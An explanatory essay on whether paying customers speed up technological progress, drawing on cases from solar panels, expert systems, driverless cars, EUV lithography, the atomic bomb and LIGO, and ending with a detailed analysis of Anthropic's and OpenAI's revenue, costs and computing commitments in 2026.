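There are good reasons to think that producing more of a technology lowers its cost. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) gives the usual argument, which is that companies learn from producing more and use that experience to make improvements that lower costs. But a neat experience curve, in which costs fall steadily as total production grows, does not prove that this happened.

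Suppose total production of a device doubles every three years, and its cost falls by 20 percent over the same period, but only because of university research that would have happened without any sales. The data would fit Wright's law perfectly, with a learning rate of 20 percent, even though production had no effect on cost. Cheaper products also attract more buyers, so the relationship may arise partly because lower costs increase production.

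These explanations are hard to tell apart in practice. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that total production usually grows so smoothly that forecasts based on production and forecasts based only on the date give similar answers. The two would differ more in an industry whose growth rate varied widely.

The answer matters for the commercial feedback loop. If costs fall because of outside research, extra customers will not speed up progress much.

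Nemet estimated how much different engineering changes had lowered the cost of solar panels. Bigger factories, more efficient cells and cheaper silicon accounted for almost all of the fall in cost, while experience on the production line played a "rather small role". Customers still mattered, because no company builds a huge factory without expecting to sell what it makes. Nemet argues that Japan's subsidy worked well because companies could see years ahead how large it would be. California's generous incentives of the early 1980s were less effective because they could suddenly disappear.

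As the world's total solar capacity grew from 2 to about 10 gigawatts in the 2000s, solar panels became more expensive. Nemet attributes roughly half of the increase to the cost of materials and the rest to subsidized buyers who were willing to pay more. An experience curve based on prices therefore reflects market conditions as well as the technology.

In 1963 Fairchild could not keep up with Apollo orders because too many of its chips were faulty. Ed Porter, a technician, suggested growing layers of silicon by a method that other engineers had recently developed for transistors, and the proportion of working chips rose more than 25-fold. The orders gave Fairchild an urgent reason to fix the problem, but the solution came from earlier research. Sales probably caused a good part of the fall in cost in both industries, though less than the learning rates alone would suggest.

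### Why small units can sell earlier

Chips and solar panels are both small products that factories make in enormous numbers. *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) tests whether this is an advantage by comparing energy technologies of very different sizes, from solar panels and electric bicycles to nuclear power stations. It calls small, cheap, repeatable units "granular" and large, expensive, indivisible ones "lumpy", and treats the difference as a matter of degree.

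The table shows some of their results. The last column gives the percentage of the variation among technologies that a simple line based on unit size or unit cost accounts for.

| Measure | Technologies with smaller or cheaper units | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Time to grow from 1% to 50% of the market | Shorter | 22% |
| Fall in cost per doubling of total capacity | Larger | 33% |
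| Fall in cost per doubling of the number of units | Larger | 33% |
| Working life | Shorter | 80% |
| Number of component parts | Fewer | 77% |

Wilson and colleagues measured learning by both capacity and number of units, because a power company can add capacity by building bigger plants or more of them. Small technologies had higher learning rates even when learning was measured by units, which removes the savings that come from size alone.

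They also examined cost overruns at 350 electricity projects. Larger hydroelectric, nuclear and other thermal plants tended to have worse overruns, while larger solar and wind farms tended to have smaller ones. A big solar farm consists of many copies of a standard part, so its builders get plenty of practice.

Unit size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in how fast technologies spread. Cars are fairly small but spread slowly, because they needed roads and changes in how people lived. The comparison also leaves out other influences, such as how profitable each technology was. Large technologies can also get cheaper when they are built bigger. Wilson and colleagues cite an estimate that building bigger plants produced almost three quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power between 1908 and 1970.

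Still, small units have a clear advantage at the start. The first customer risks the price of one panel instead of a whole power station, and a supplier can serve someone who needs very little. Nemet's book *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* notes that the largest uses of solar panels are a billion times bigger than the smallest. Small units also give engineers more chances to learn. A billion dollars might buy one large plant or 10 million panels at $100 each, and a company that has made 10 million panels has doubled its total production 23 times since its first one.

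This advantage depends on the size of the smallest product that is useful to a customer, which may be much larger than the smallest part. A single solar cell can run a calculator, but a quantum computer may need tens of thousands of qubits before it can do anything a business would pay for. For a fusion company selling to an electricity company, the smallest useful product is a whole reactor.

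## Can a technology with paying customers still fall years behind?

Paying customers do not guarantee that a technology will arrive on time. Extreme ultraviolet lithography reached chip factories about 13 years late, although chip makers had huge sales throughout its development. Car companies sold driver-assistance features to millions of people while missing their promised dates for driverless cars. In the 1980s, businesses bought artificial intelligence products from companies that later went bankrupt. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb had nothing to sell, yet finished within months of their target.

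Sales speed up a project only if the revenue funds the remaining work. In several of these cases, most of the revenue went to other things.

### Expert systems and Lisp machines

An expert system is a program made of if-then rules, which programmers write after questioning human specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, used one called XCON to check that each customer's order included all the necessary parts. *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), an annual review from a Cutter Information Corp. trade newsletter, counted several hundred medium-sized and large expert systems in use, and several thousand smaller ones.

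Many buyers also needed a Lisp machine, a computer designed to run Lisp, the favourite programming language of AI researchers. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, puts sales of these machines at $85 million in 1985 and $200 million in 1986. The leading maker, Symbolics, cut its price from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. When silicon transistors became cheaper, new groups of customers appeared and revenue grew, but Lisp machines attracted few new customers because by 1987 nearly everyone who wanted one already had one.

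Ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems had also become good enough to run Lisp, and they cost much less. Phillips notes that makers of general-purpose chips tended to have larger research budgets than makers of specialised ones. The Lisp machine companies were therefore competing against products with a much bigger commercial feedback loop, in which customers of every kind paid for improvements. Lisp Machines Inc. filed for bankruptcy in 1987. Symbolics laid off 225 of its 640 workers in 1988, according to KubeDojo's online history *The Second AI Winter*, and filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

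Some of the industry's sales were really external funding. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) shows that federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. Part of the increase came from Strategic Computing, a DARPA programme with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years, and the Lisp machine market depended heavily on it. DARPA then became more sceptical, and KubeDojo reports that one of its offices cut its budget for AI and robotics from about $47 million in 1987 to under $31 million in 1989. The office's director, Jack Schwartz, considered AI promising but thought that computers were too weak and the ideas not yet ready. Companies that had relied on government contracts to grow found it hard to switch to corporate customers.

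Expert systems were also expensive to maintain. The National Research Council reports that some companies earned substantial returns from them, while others found them "brittle", because a small change in knowledge or practice could make a system obsolete. XCON had more than 6,200 rules, according to KubeDojo, and its developers expected about half to change each year, or about 12 every working day.

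Suppliers had hoped to sell software as a finished product, but most customers could not install it without a lot of help. Phillips explains that this hurt profits because a software company can sell another copy at almost no extra cost, while a consulting business has to hire more people to serve more customers.

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, puts more of the blame on management. Most of the systems in the study fell into disuse between 1987 and 1992, while about a third continued to thrive. Gill found that the abandoned systems had generally failed because users had not accepted them, developers had left, or the company's priorities had changed, rather than for technical or economic reasons. But the technology was probably partly responsible, since a program that needs a dozen changes a day is unusually vulnerable when its developers leave.

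Software sales grew far more slowly than people had expected, though they did not collapse as Lisp machine sales did. Cutter Information Corp. had forecast that companies would buy 400 expert-system tools for mainframe computers in 1989, up from 175 the year before, but they bought about 237. Forecasters had predicted a $4 billion market for expert systems, but Gill reports that it was about a tenth of that size.

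The US Department of Commerce's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* found that AI suppliers more than doubled their revenue between 1988 and 1993. By then, 70 to 80 percent of the 500 largest American companies used AI to some degree. But four publicly traded suppliers together lost $106 million on sales of $473 million over those six years.

These companies could not have paid for the field's research even if they had been profitable. In 1993 AI suppliers sold slightly over $200 million of products in North America. If they had spent 13 percent of that on research, as semiconductor companies did in 1959, they would have spent about $26 million. American AI research cost a little over $200 million a year, and the federal government paid for three quarters of it. The Department of Commerce warned that companies would not come close to replacing the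 research money the military was cutting.

Expert systems had no agreed finishing date, but Cyc, a more ambitious project of the same period, did. It began in 1984 and aimed to give computers common sense by writing down everyday facts in a form they could use. A research consortium funded by the Pentagon and several corporations ran it for its first ten years. Phillips reports that its developers first estimated it would take ten years, and in 1989 they still thought five more would be enough. By 1999 they expected a consumer product to take about another ten.

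### Driverless cars

The Strategic Computing programme also paid for a driverless vehicle. Roland's *Strategic Computing* (2002) describes a demonstration in November 1987 in which the vehicle averaged 14 kilometres an hour and steered around plastic rubbish bins. The next day Takeo Kanade, a robotics researcher, told a review panel that the project was "too much demo-driven". Its engineers were spending much of their time assembling existing techniques for the next demonstration. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on its first phase. Milestones can replace customers as a test of progress, but here meeting them took effort away from the research.

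Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University kept working on their own vehicles. In 1995 one of the vehicles steered itself for 98 percent of a 2,800-mile trip across the United States, while the researchers worked the accelerator and brakes. Even if the car had controlled its own speed, it would have needed a driver for the whole trip, because someone had to be ready to steer the other 2 percent.

Large companies took up the problem after 2009, when Google started its driverless-car project. They had plenty of money from other products and made confident forecasts.

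| Company | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google | In 2012, that ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years | Its successor, Waymo, opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 |
| Tesla | In 2016, that one of its cars would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not hold the demonstration; its first taxi service began in June 2025, with an employee in each car |
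| Ford | In 2016, that it would supply cars without steering wheels to ride services by 2021 | Ford closed Argo AI, its driverless-car venture, in 2022 |
| General Motors | In 2017, that it would launch a large driverless taxi service in 2019 | General Motors stopped funding its taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion |

Sales of driver assistance grew throughout this period. Mobileye, which supplies cameras and chips for it, had sales of about $2.1 billion in 2023. Tesla charged customers thousands of dollars for a package called Full Self-Driving that still required them to watch the road.

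Tesla sold driver assistance and planned to improve it until the car no longer needed a driver. This brings in revenue early, and customers' cars collect data on unusual situations. But there is a long middle period in which improvements add little value for customers. Suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles. An owner who drives 12,000 miles a year has to step in about once a year, and may be delighted with the product. If engineers make the car a hundred times safer, the owner still has to watch the road, so the car may not be worth much more to them. A driverless taxi company could not operate without that improvement, because at one mistake every 10,000 miles, a fleet that drove 33 million miles in three months would make 3,300 dangerous mistakes with nobody at the wheel.

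Better assistance can also make drivers less attentive. In the early 2010s Google lent employees cars that could drive themselves on freeways, on condition that they kept watching the road. Cameras in the cars showed some employees napping or using their phones. Google gave up on driver assistance and decided to build a car that would never need a human to take over.

This driverless-first approach left Waymo with almost nothing to sell for about a decade. It depended on funding from its parent company, Alphabet, which makes most of its money from advertising, and later from outside investors as well. Waymo had to cross a threshold before it could sell driverless rides, but it could then expand city by city, starting with a small area and adding others once the cars worked there.

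Waymo was selling rides without anyone at the wheel years before Tesla was, although Tesla earned far more from automated driving in the meantime. That does not make going straight to driverless cars the safer choice. Ford and General Motors both tried it and gave up, saying they would concentrate on driver assistance instead. Existing sales of driver assistance had made it a more attractive investment.

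By late 2026 paid driverless service was a real but limited business. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo was open to the public in 14 cities by September. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) lists Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleet in each metropolitan area, which add up to more than 3,600 cars, about a third of them in and around San Francisco.

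*Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, 50 percent more than a year earlier. But over the whole third quarter, its cars drove 47.9 percent of their miles in the state without a passenger. Remote staff also had to help a car about four times for every hundred rides. The empty miles and remote help both add to the cost of a service that has to compete with human drivers.

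Regulators can still take away part of the market. In November, California banned Waymo from its freeways after cars drove into work zones, and the company stopped freeway rides in all its cities, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). Waymo had already suspended freeway rides for more than two months earlier in the year.

### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

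Chip makers use light to print circuits on silicon, and shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. For about two decades the most advanced factories have used 193-nanometre light. Extreme ultraviolet light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, but air and glass absorb it, so the printing machine needs a vacuum inside and mirrors instead of lenses.

In 1997 Intel and other chip makers formed a partnership with three American national laboratories to develop the method. When the partners unveiled a prototype in 2001, they expected factories to start using the method in about 2005. Samsung began production with it in 2018, and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC followed in 2019.

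The hardest problem in extreme ultraviolet lithography was making the light bright enough. A laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, and the hot tin gives off the light. If the light is too dim, the machine prints too few chips an hour to be worth its price. ASML, the machine's Dutch manufacturer, needed about 250 watts and first reached that level in 2017. This made it a threshold technology, even though it belonged to an industry where improvements usually pay off incrementally.

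Chip makers continued to improve their products while they waited for the new machine. They put water between the lens and the silicon to sharpen the image, and printed the finest layers in several steps instead of one. The income from these methods paid for continued work on the new machine, but the methods also made it less urgent, because it had to outperform older machines that were still improving.

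In 2012, seven years after the original target, ASML's three biggest customers agreed to invest in the company.

| Customer | Price of shares | Share of ASML | Research funding over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | €2.5 billion | 15% | €829 million |
| TSMC | €838 million | 5% | €276 million |
| Samsung | €503 million | 3% | €276 million |

Less of this money went into the new machines than the headline figures suggest. ASML returned the €3.85 billion from the share sales to its other shareholders, which left about €1.38 billion for research. Intel reserved two thirds of its research contribution for equipment to handle larger silicon wafers, a project the industry later shelved. Still, €1.38 billion over five years was a large sum for ASML, which spent about €590 million on research in 2012.

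Factories then waited another six years. The customers' money did not bring the method quickly, but they invested more even after years of missed dates. They wanted the improvement ASML was trying to make, and they could afford to pay for it in advance. By contrast, buyers who contract for fusion power usually pay the developer nothing until the plant delivers electricity.

### The fission bomb and gravitational waves

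A fission bomb has an unusually hard threshold, because it needs a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium to explode. In early 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton proposed that the American project achieve a nuclear chain reaction by January 1943 and a bomb by January 1945. His team achieved the chain reaction a month early, and the project tested a bomb in July 1945, about six months late. A more optimistic British committee had thought in 1941 that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

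The US government funded the atomic bomb with about $2 billion of wartime spending instead of revenue. It feared that Germany would build a bomb first, so it cared more about speed than about money. The project's leaders built full-scale plants for three ways of enriching uranium, as well as reactors for making plutonium, before they knew which would work best. Roberts and Weitzman's rule for funding research instead favours cheap, informative tests before expensive construction. The project's approach was wasteful, but it made a single failure less likely to stop the work. In 1944, for example, scientists discovered that the simplest bomb design would not work with plutonium, so they moved most of their effort to another design they had already begun to study.

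The search for gravitational waves took much longer. Einstein's theory of gravity predicts that violent events in space, such as colliding black holes, send out ripples that slightly stretch and squeeze everything they pass through. The American observatory LIGO looks for these ripples by bouncing laser beams along tunnels four kilometres long. A typical wave changes the length of a tunnel by far less than the width of a proton.

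Gravitational-wave detection had no paying customers, so the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, paid for most of the work, spending about $1.1 billion over roughly 40 years. LIGO's first detectors ran from 2002 to 2010 without finding any waves. The foundation had already agreed to pay for better detectors, which detected a wave in September 2015, shortly before their first official observing run.

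The foundation could check LIGO's progress before any discovery because researchers could measure the detectors' sensitivity. A detector three times as sensitive can pick up the same event from three times as far away, so it covers 27 times the volume of space. Physicists could combine that volume with estimates of how often black holes and dense stars collide to work out roughly how sensitive a detector had to be. The first detectors found nothing, which was disappointing but did not mean the plan was wrong.

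Whether LIGO was late depends on which forecast you use. Kip Thorne, one of its founders, bet a colleague in 1981 that someone would detect gravitational waves before the end of the century, and lost by about 15 years. The more cautious proposal that won LIGO its construction money in the early 1990s described a discovery as likely only with the improved detectors.

### Does revenue prevent delay?

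The table sorts the main cases by whether they had revenue and how late they were. A slip counts as large if the goal was still unmet five years after an early date given by the people working on it. Expert systems had no such date, so their sales forecast is the benchmark instead.

| | No large slip | Large slip |
|---|---|---|
| **Substantial revenue on the way** | Computer chips | Extreme ultraviolet lithography, driverless cars, expert systems |
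| **Little or no revenue on the way** | The fission bomb | Gravitational-wave detection, the ITER fusion machine |

Chips are in the first column because Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, predicted in 1965 that a chip would hold about 65,000 components by 1975, and the industry came close. In 2006, ITER's planners expected to start the machine in 2016, about 18 years earlier than the currently planned date. Driverless cars are in the second column because most people still could not use one in 2026, nine years after the date Google gave.

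Both rows include large slips, so revenue does not rule out a long delay, though it may have shortened some delays. Nobody can know how late extreme ultraviolet lithography would have been without money from older chips, or whether it would have arrived at all. In the growth model, revenue reduced a 50-year slip to six years, but the model assumed that all the revenue paid for the remaining work. Most of the money that drivers spent on assistance features did not pay for removing the driver.

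The cases better support the idea that revenue helps a project survive a delay. ASML and its customers could afford to keep going for 13 years after their target date. But revenue did not save the Lisp machine companies once a cheaper product appeared. A company's owners can also decide not to spend revenue on the original goal, as when Ford and General Motors abandoned driverless taxis while their other businesses were still earning money. LIGO survived with no revenue. The surviving projects all had a funder who wanted the final result and could afford to wait for it.

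Seven cases are too few to support a general rule, especially since most were chosen because they seemed to contradict the simple version of the distinction. The number of entries in each box therefore doesn't show how common each outcome is. Famous successes are also easier to find than projects that ran out of money and disappeared, so threshold projects probably look more successful here than they are.

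Whether a technology counts as late can depend on which forecast it is judged against. Solar panels steadily got cheaper, but they missed the target the US government set in the 1970s of 50 cents per watt by 1986, in 1975 dollars. Buyers did not see an equivalent price until about 2010. A fairer test would take every dated forecast from an old list, including those for forgotten technologies, first record which technologies had customers, and then check which were late.

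## How strong is AI's commercial feedback loop in 2026?

The leading AI companies reinvested a much larger share of their revenue in their product than carmakers did of their income from driver assistance. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent 57 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 on computing power, which it uses to serve customers and develop new models. Sales covered about 96 percent of its operating costs. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, relied far more on investors in 2025, when sales covered about 38 percent of its costs.

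The loop is much stronger than it was a year earlier, but it depends on continued growth. Anthropic has agreed to buy far more computing power over the next few years than its current customers could pay for.

### Who paid before there was revenue

Language models, which learn to predict text, earned very little until the end of 2022. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3 had found only a niche market. *An update on AI's most important number*, by You and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's 2022 revenue at about $28 million, including the first month of ChatGPT.

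Donors, investors and other businesses paid for the research instead. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory funded by donations, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it in 2019. Google's advertising profits funded the research that produced the transformer, the design behind most large language models. In May 2021, a few months after its founding, Anthropic raised $124 million, more than four times OpenAI's revenue in 2022. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, lists Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor in that round.

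Before ChatGPT, language models depended on outside funding almost as heavily as fusion does now, but they needed much less of it, and a few customers were already paying for early versions.

### From better models to revenue

The table shows You and Bye's figures for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Run-rate revenue is revenue from a recent month or quarter, scaled up to a full year.

| Date | Combined run-rate revenue | Growth since the previous date |
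|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1 times |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.6 times |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 3.5 times, in about seven months |

Revenue grew fastest after big improvements in what the models could do. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised OpenAI's revenue from tens of millions of dollars to an annual run rate of $1 billion in 2023. You and Bye suggest that the 2026 surge came from coding agents, programs that carry out programming jobs on their own, which became good enough for many buyers around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

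The timing alone does not prove that better models caused the growth, because customers can keep adopting a product for years after it stops improving. Buyers' choices between suppliers are more direct evidence. Sacra reports that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic, and shift work between them as new releases change which model does a task best. Some of that switching only moves revenue from one company to the other, so You and Bye also add the two companies' revenue together.

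Anthropic's existing customers are also spending more. At the end of September, those who had been customers a year earlier were paying about nine times as much as they did at that time. Some were giving the models harder work, and others were giving more employees access. If most of the increase came from wider access, revenue will level off as customers finish adopting the models, even if the models keep improving.

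Growth has already slowed. The two companies' combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, then took about four months to double again. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third, when it reached $17.0 billion, according to the company's share-offering documents (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The quarterly increase also fell in dollars, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

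*Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October. The company multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees, so one busy month can raise the figure considerably. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives $67.8 billion. Ehsan calculates that the run rate rose about 14 percent in October. That would compound to about 48 percent a quarter, close to the third quarter's growth.

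Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through cloud platforms differently, so their revenues are not directly comparable. Suppose a customer pays $100 for AI through a platform that keeps $20. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and treats the platform's $20 as a cost, while OpenAI records only the $80 it receives. This makes Anthropic's revenue look too large relative to OpenAI's. The difference affects growth rates less, as long as the share of sales through cloud platforms stays about the same.

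### From revenue to investment

Investors have responded to this revenue by offering more money at higher valuations. The table combines Sacra's figures for Anthropic with IPO figures from *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026).

| Date | Amount raised | Value placed on the company |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion |
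| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion |
| November 2026 | $81 billion | $1.5 trillion |

Fusion investors have to judge a company by its experiments and promises, but investors in Anthropic can also look at its sales. Anthropic's investors are still betting heavily on the future, since a $1.5 trillion valuation is more than 18 times the October revenue run rate.

Investors also seem to respond to bad news. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) reported in early November that some investors were considering valuing Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, after earlier expectations of about $2 trillion. OpenAI had reportedly cut its latest fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion. 吕 attributes the change to falling technology shares, higher borrowing costs and doubts about how soon spending on computing power would pay off. Demand for Anthropic's shares was nevertheless strong, and the company sold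 them for $83 each, above the expected range of $70 to $78.

### From investment to computing power

AI companies spend much of their money on data-centre chips, which they mostly rent. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year.

Money takes time to turn into computing power. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, explains that Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, so it has to predict its sales. It seems to have underestimated them. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic expected its revenue to grow fourfold or less in 2026, but by the end of October its run rate had grown ninefold. The company had to rent extra capacity at short notice and a higher price. At times it has wanted more than cloud providers would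 supply, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*.

This expensive capacity contributed to Anthropic's third-quarter loss. Some reports attributed a loss to computing costs, and others attributed a different loss to accounting changes.

Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, meaning that running the business cost that much more than it brought in as revenue. In its filing, quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the company attributes the loss primarily to $5.0 billion of short-term computing power and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. The donation charges involved no cash, and without them Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. But its computing bill rose by $4.3 billion from the previous quarter, which used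 up most of the $5.4 billion increase in revenue.

Anthropic's net loss, which also includes the cost of financing the company, was $23.3 billion. About $21.9 billion of it came from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are loans that can turn into shares, so they become a bigger liability on paper when the company becomes more valuable. Anthropic did not spend that money, so the operating loss is the better guide to whether sales can pay for development.

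### How much do sales pay for?

The table compares revenue with operating costs. The OpenAI figures come from a leaked financial statement that Cape Fear Advisors describes in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

| Company and period | Revenue | Operating costs | Share covered by sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.2 billion | $3.3 billion | 35% |
| OpenAI, all of 2025 | $13.1 billion | $34.0 billion | 38% |
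| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion | 96% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion | 97% |

Investors had to cover about 62 cents of every dollar OpenAI spent in 2025, compared with 3 or 4 cents at Anthropic in 2026. OpenAI's revenue run rate tripled in the year to August 2026, so investors may now be covering a smaller share of its spending, depending on how fast its costs grew.

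Anthropic's customers paid it slightly more cash than it spent on running costs in the first nine months of 2026. Its operations brought in a net $6.6 billion, after using a net $2 billion a year earlier. Part of the improvement in the first half came from the timing of payments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it.

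But these figures leave out much of the money that others are risking on Anthropic's future sales. Its suppliers build and equip data centres before Anthropic can use them, often with borrowed money, because it has promised to pay later. By November, Anthropic's commitments had reached $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing power and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

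The first year looks manageable. Excluding the donation charges, Anthropic's other costs would come to about $23 billion a year if they stayed at their third-quarter level. Adding the $70.7 billion brings the total to about $93 billion, 15 percent more than the October run rate. Another month of growth like October's would nearly close that gap.

Anthropic needs much more growth to meet its commitments in the following years. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, these commitments average about $117 billion a year. If revenue stayed at the October run rate and Anthropic still spent 58 percent of it on computing power, as in the third quarter, it could pay $47 billion a year, or about 40 percent of them. To cover them all at the same 58 percent, it would need revenue of about $200 billion a year. Williams (2026) also concludes in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that annual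 revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

### From computing power to better models

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in what AI models can do in recent years. Algorithmic progress means better methods, which get more out of the same number of calculations. Using extra computing power to train models for longer has contributed less. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, including some that advanced the state of the art. Kaplan adds that outsiders have usually overestimated how much computing power the training took.

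If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, 10²⁶ operations would take roughly 69 million chip-hours and cost about $208 million. That is 2 percent of Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter, so most of the spending must go to other things, such as answering customers' requests, running experiments and training models that never go on sale.

The computing power used to answer requests is a cost of production, like the silicon in a chip, and doesn't improve the next model. Anthropic's total spending on computing power includes both this cost and research, so the share of revenue that pays for improvement could be much smaller than 57 percent.

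Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better methods. Revenue can therefore speed up progress by paying for researchers and their experiments, even if the final training runs grow slowly.

An outside estimate also suggests that better methods matter a great deal. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a company also doubled the computing power it used for training, the combined effect would equal using 12 times as much computing power with last year's methods. Measured in doublings, better methods would account for about 72 percent of that gain.

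As with solar panels, it is hard to tell how much of this progress customers caused. Some of the ideas would have come from universities or investor-funded companies even without any sales. Competitors can also learn from one another's methods, so a company does not keep all the benefit of the research its customers pay for. Still, experiments at this scale cost far more than most universities can afford, and Anthropic's sales now cover costs that investors had to cover in 2025.

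Anthropic also hopes to shorten the loop by having its models do AI research, so that each model would help build the next before any customer had paid for it. Mowshowitz describes this as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and reports that the company believes it will lose to its rivals if this fails. Rijo quotes a warning in the filing that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress. 吕 explains that the definition requires as much progress in one year as the field made in two between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic has not concluded that any existing model meets that definition.

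### A formal model of the loop

*GATE* (2025), by Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, models a similar loop for the whole economy. The economy spends part of its output on chips and on research into better software. Computing power multiplied by software efficiency is called effective compute. Some effective compute trains new AI systems, which increases the range of tasks AI can do, and the rest runs the trained systems as additional workers. Both uses increase output, part of which pays for more chips and research.

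The model also includes two effects that slow the loop. Software improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easier ideas, and expanding rapidly costs more per chip than expanding gradually. Anthropic's experience with short-term capacity is a real-world example of the second effect.

GATE differs most from the real world in how investors decide to invest. In the basic version, they can foresee what additional computing power will be worth, so they pay for it long before there is any revenue. With the standard settings, they invest far more than companies did in 2025. Real investors can't foresee the future, and they rely on revenue partly as evidence that the technology merits more investment.

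GATE is therefore useful for working out what would follow if the loop worked well, but it isn't evidence that today's loop is strong. It also assumes that enough effective compute would eventually automate every task, which current revenue can't establish.

### Is AI investment a bubble?

In a bubble, investors pay far more for a business than it can ever earn. Critics of AI spending point out that some of the biggest investors in AI companies are also their suppliers. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on the cloud company's services. The cloud company then reports $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything.

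Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, both own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft at $269 billion or more. Ehsan notes that some of the money Amazon and Alphabet invest comes back to them as cloud spending, which makes it hard to know how much demand there would be without the investment. Amazon's second-quarter profit included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mostly from its interest in Anthropic. OpenAI paid nearly half of its 2025 costs to Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders.

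This is a good reason to be cautious about the cloud companies' sales, but it matters less for Anthropic's own revenue. More than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September, up from about 950 a year earlier. About 40 million smaller customers provided 26 percent of its revenue. Its third-quarter sales exceeded its entire computing bill by $7 billion, so it did not need its suppliers' investments to pay them. OpenAI's 2025 sales did not cover what it paid Microsoft, so the criticism applies much more strongly to OpenAI, at least in that year.

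Anthropic's customers could still be a weak point. The five largest provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Payments from a start-up that loses money are in effect external funding passed through another company. Lisp machine makers had a similar problem in the 1980s, when much of their market depended on government research money.

The mismatch between long commitments and short contracts is a more serious problem. Usage fees make up 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue, and customers can cut their usage at any time. At the end of September, customers were under contract to buy another $13.8 billion of services. Anthropic's own commitments were about 65 times as large, and some require the company to pay for computing power even if it goes unused.

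Because companies have to order computing power far ahead, slower growth could cause trouble even if sales kept rising. Suppose a company with sales of $80 billion expects them to triple in a year and commits to spending 58 percent of the expected revenue, or $139 billion, on computing power. If sales grow by only 50 percent, to $120 billion, its computing bill will be larger than its entire revenue.

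Anthropic has some protection against this. According to 吕, about $213.8 billion of its commitments either depend on conditions such as regulatory approval or can be cancelled before they take effect. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports a 90-day notice period in its contracts with SpaceX. Anthropic also had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Together with the $81 billion from its share sale, that is enough to pay the first year's commitments three times over.

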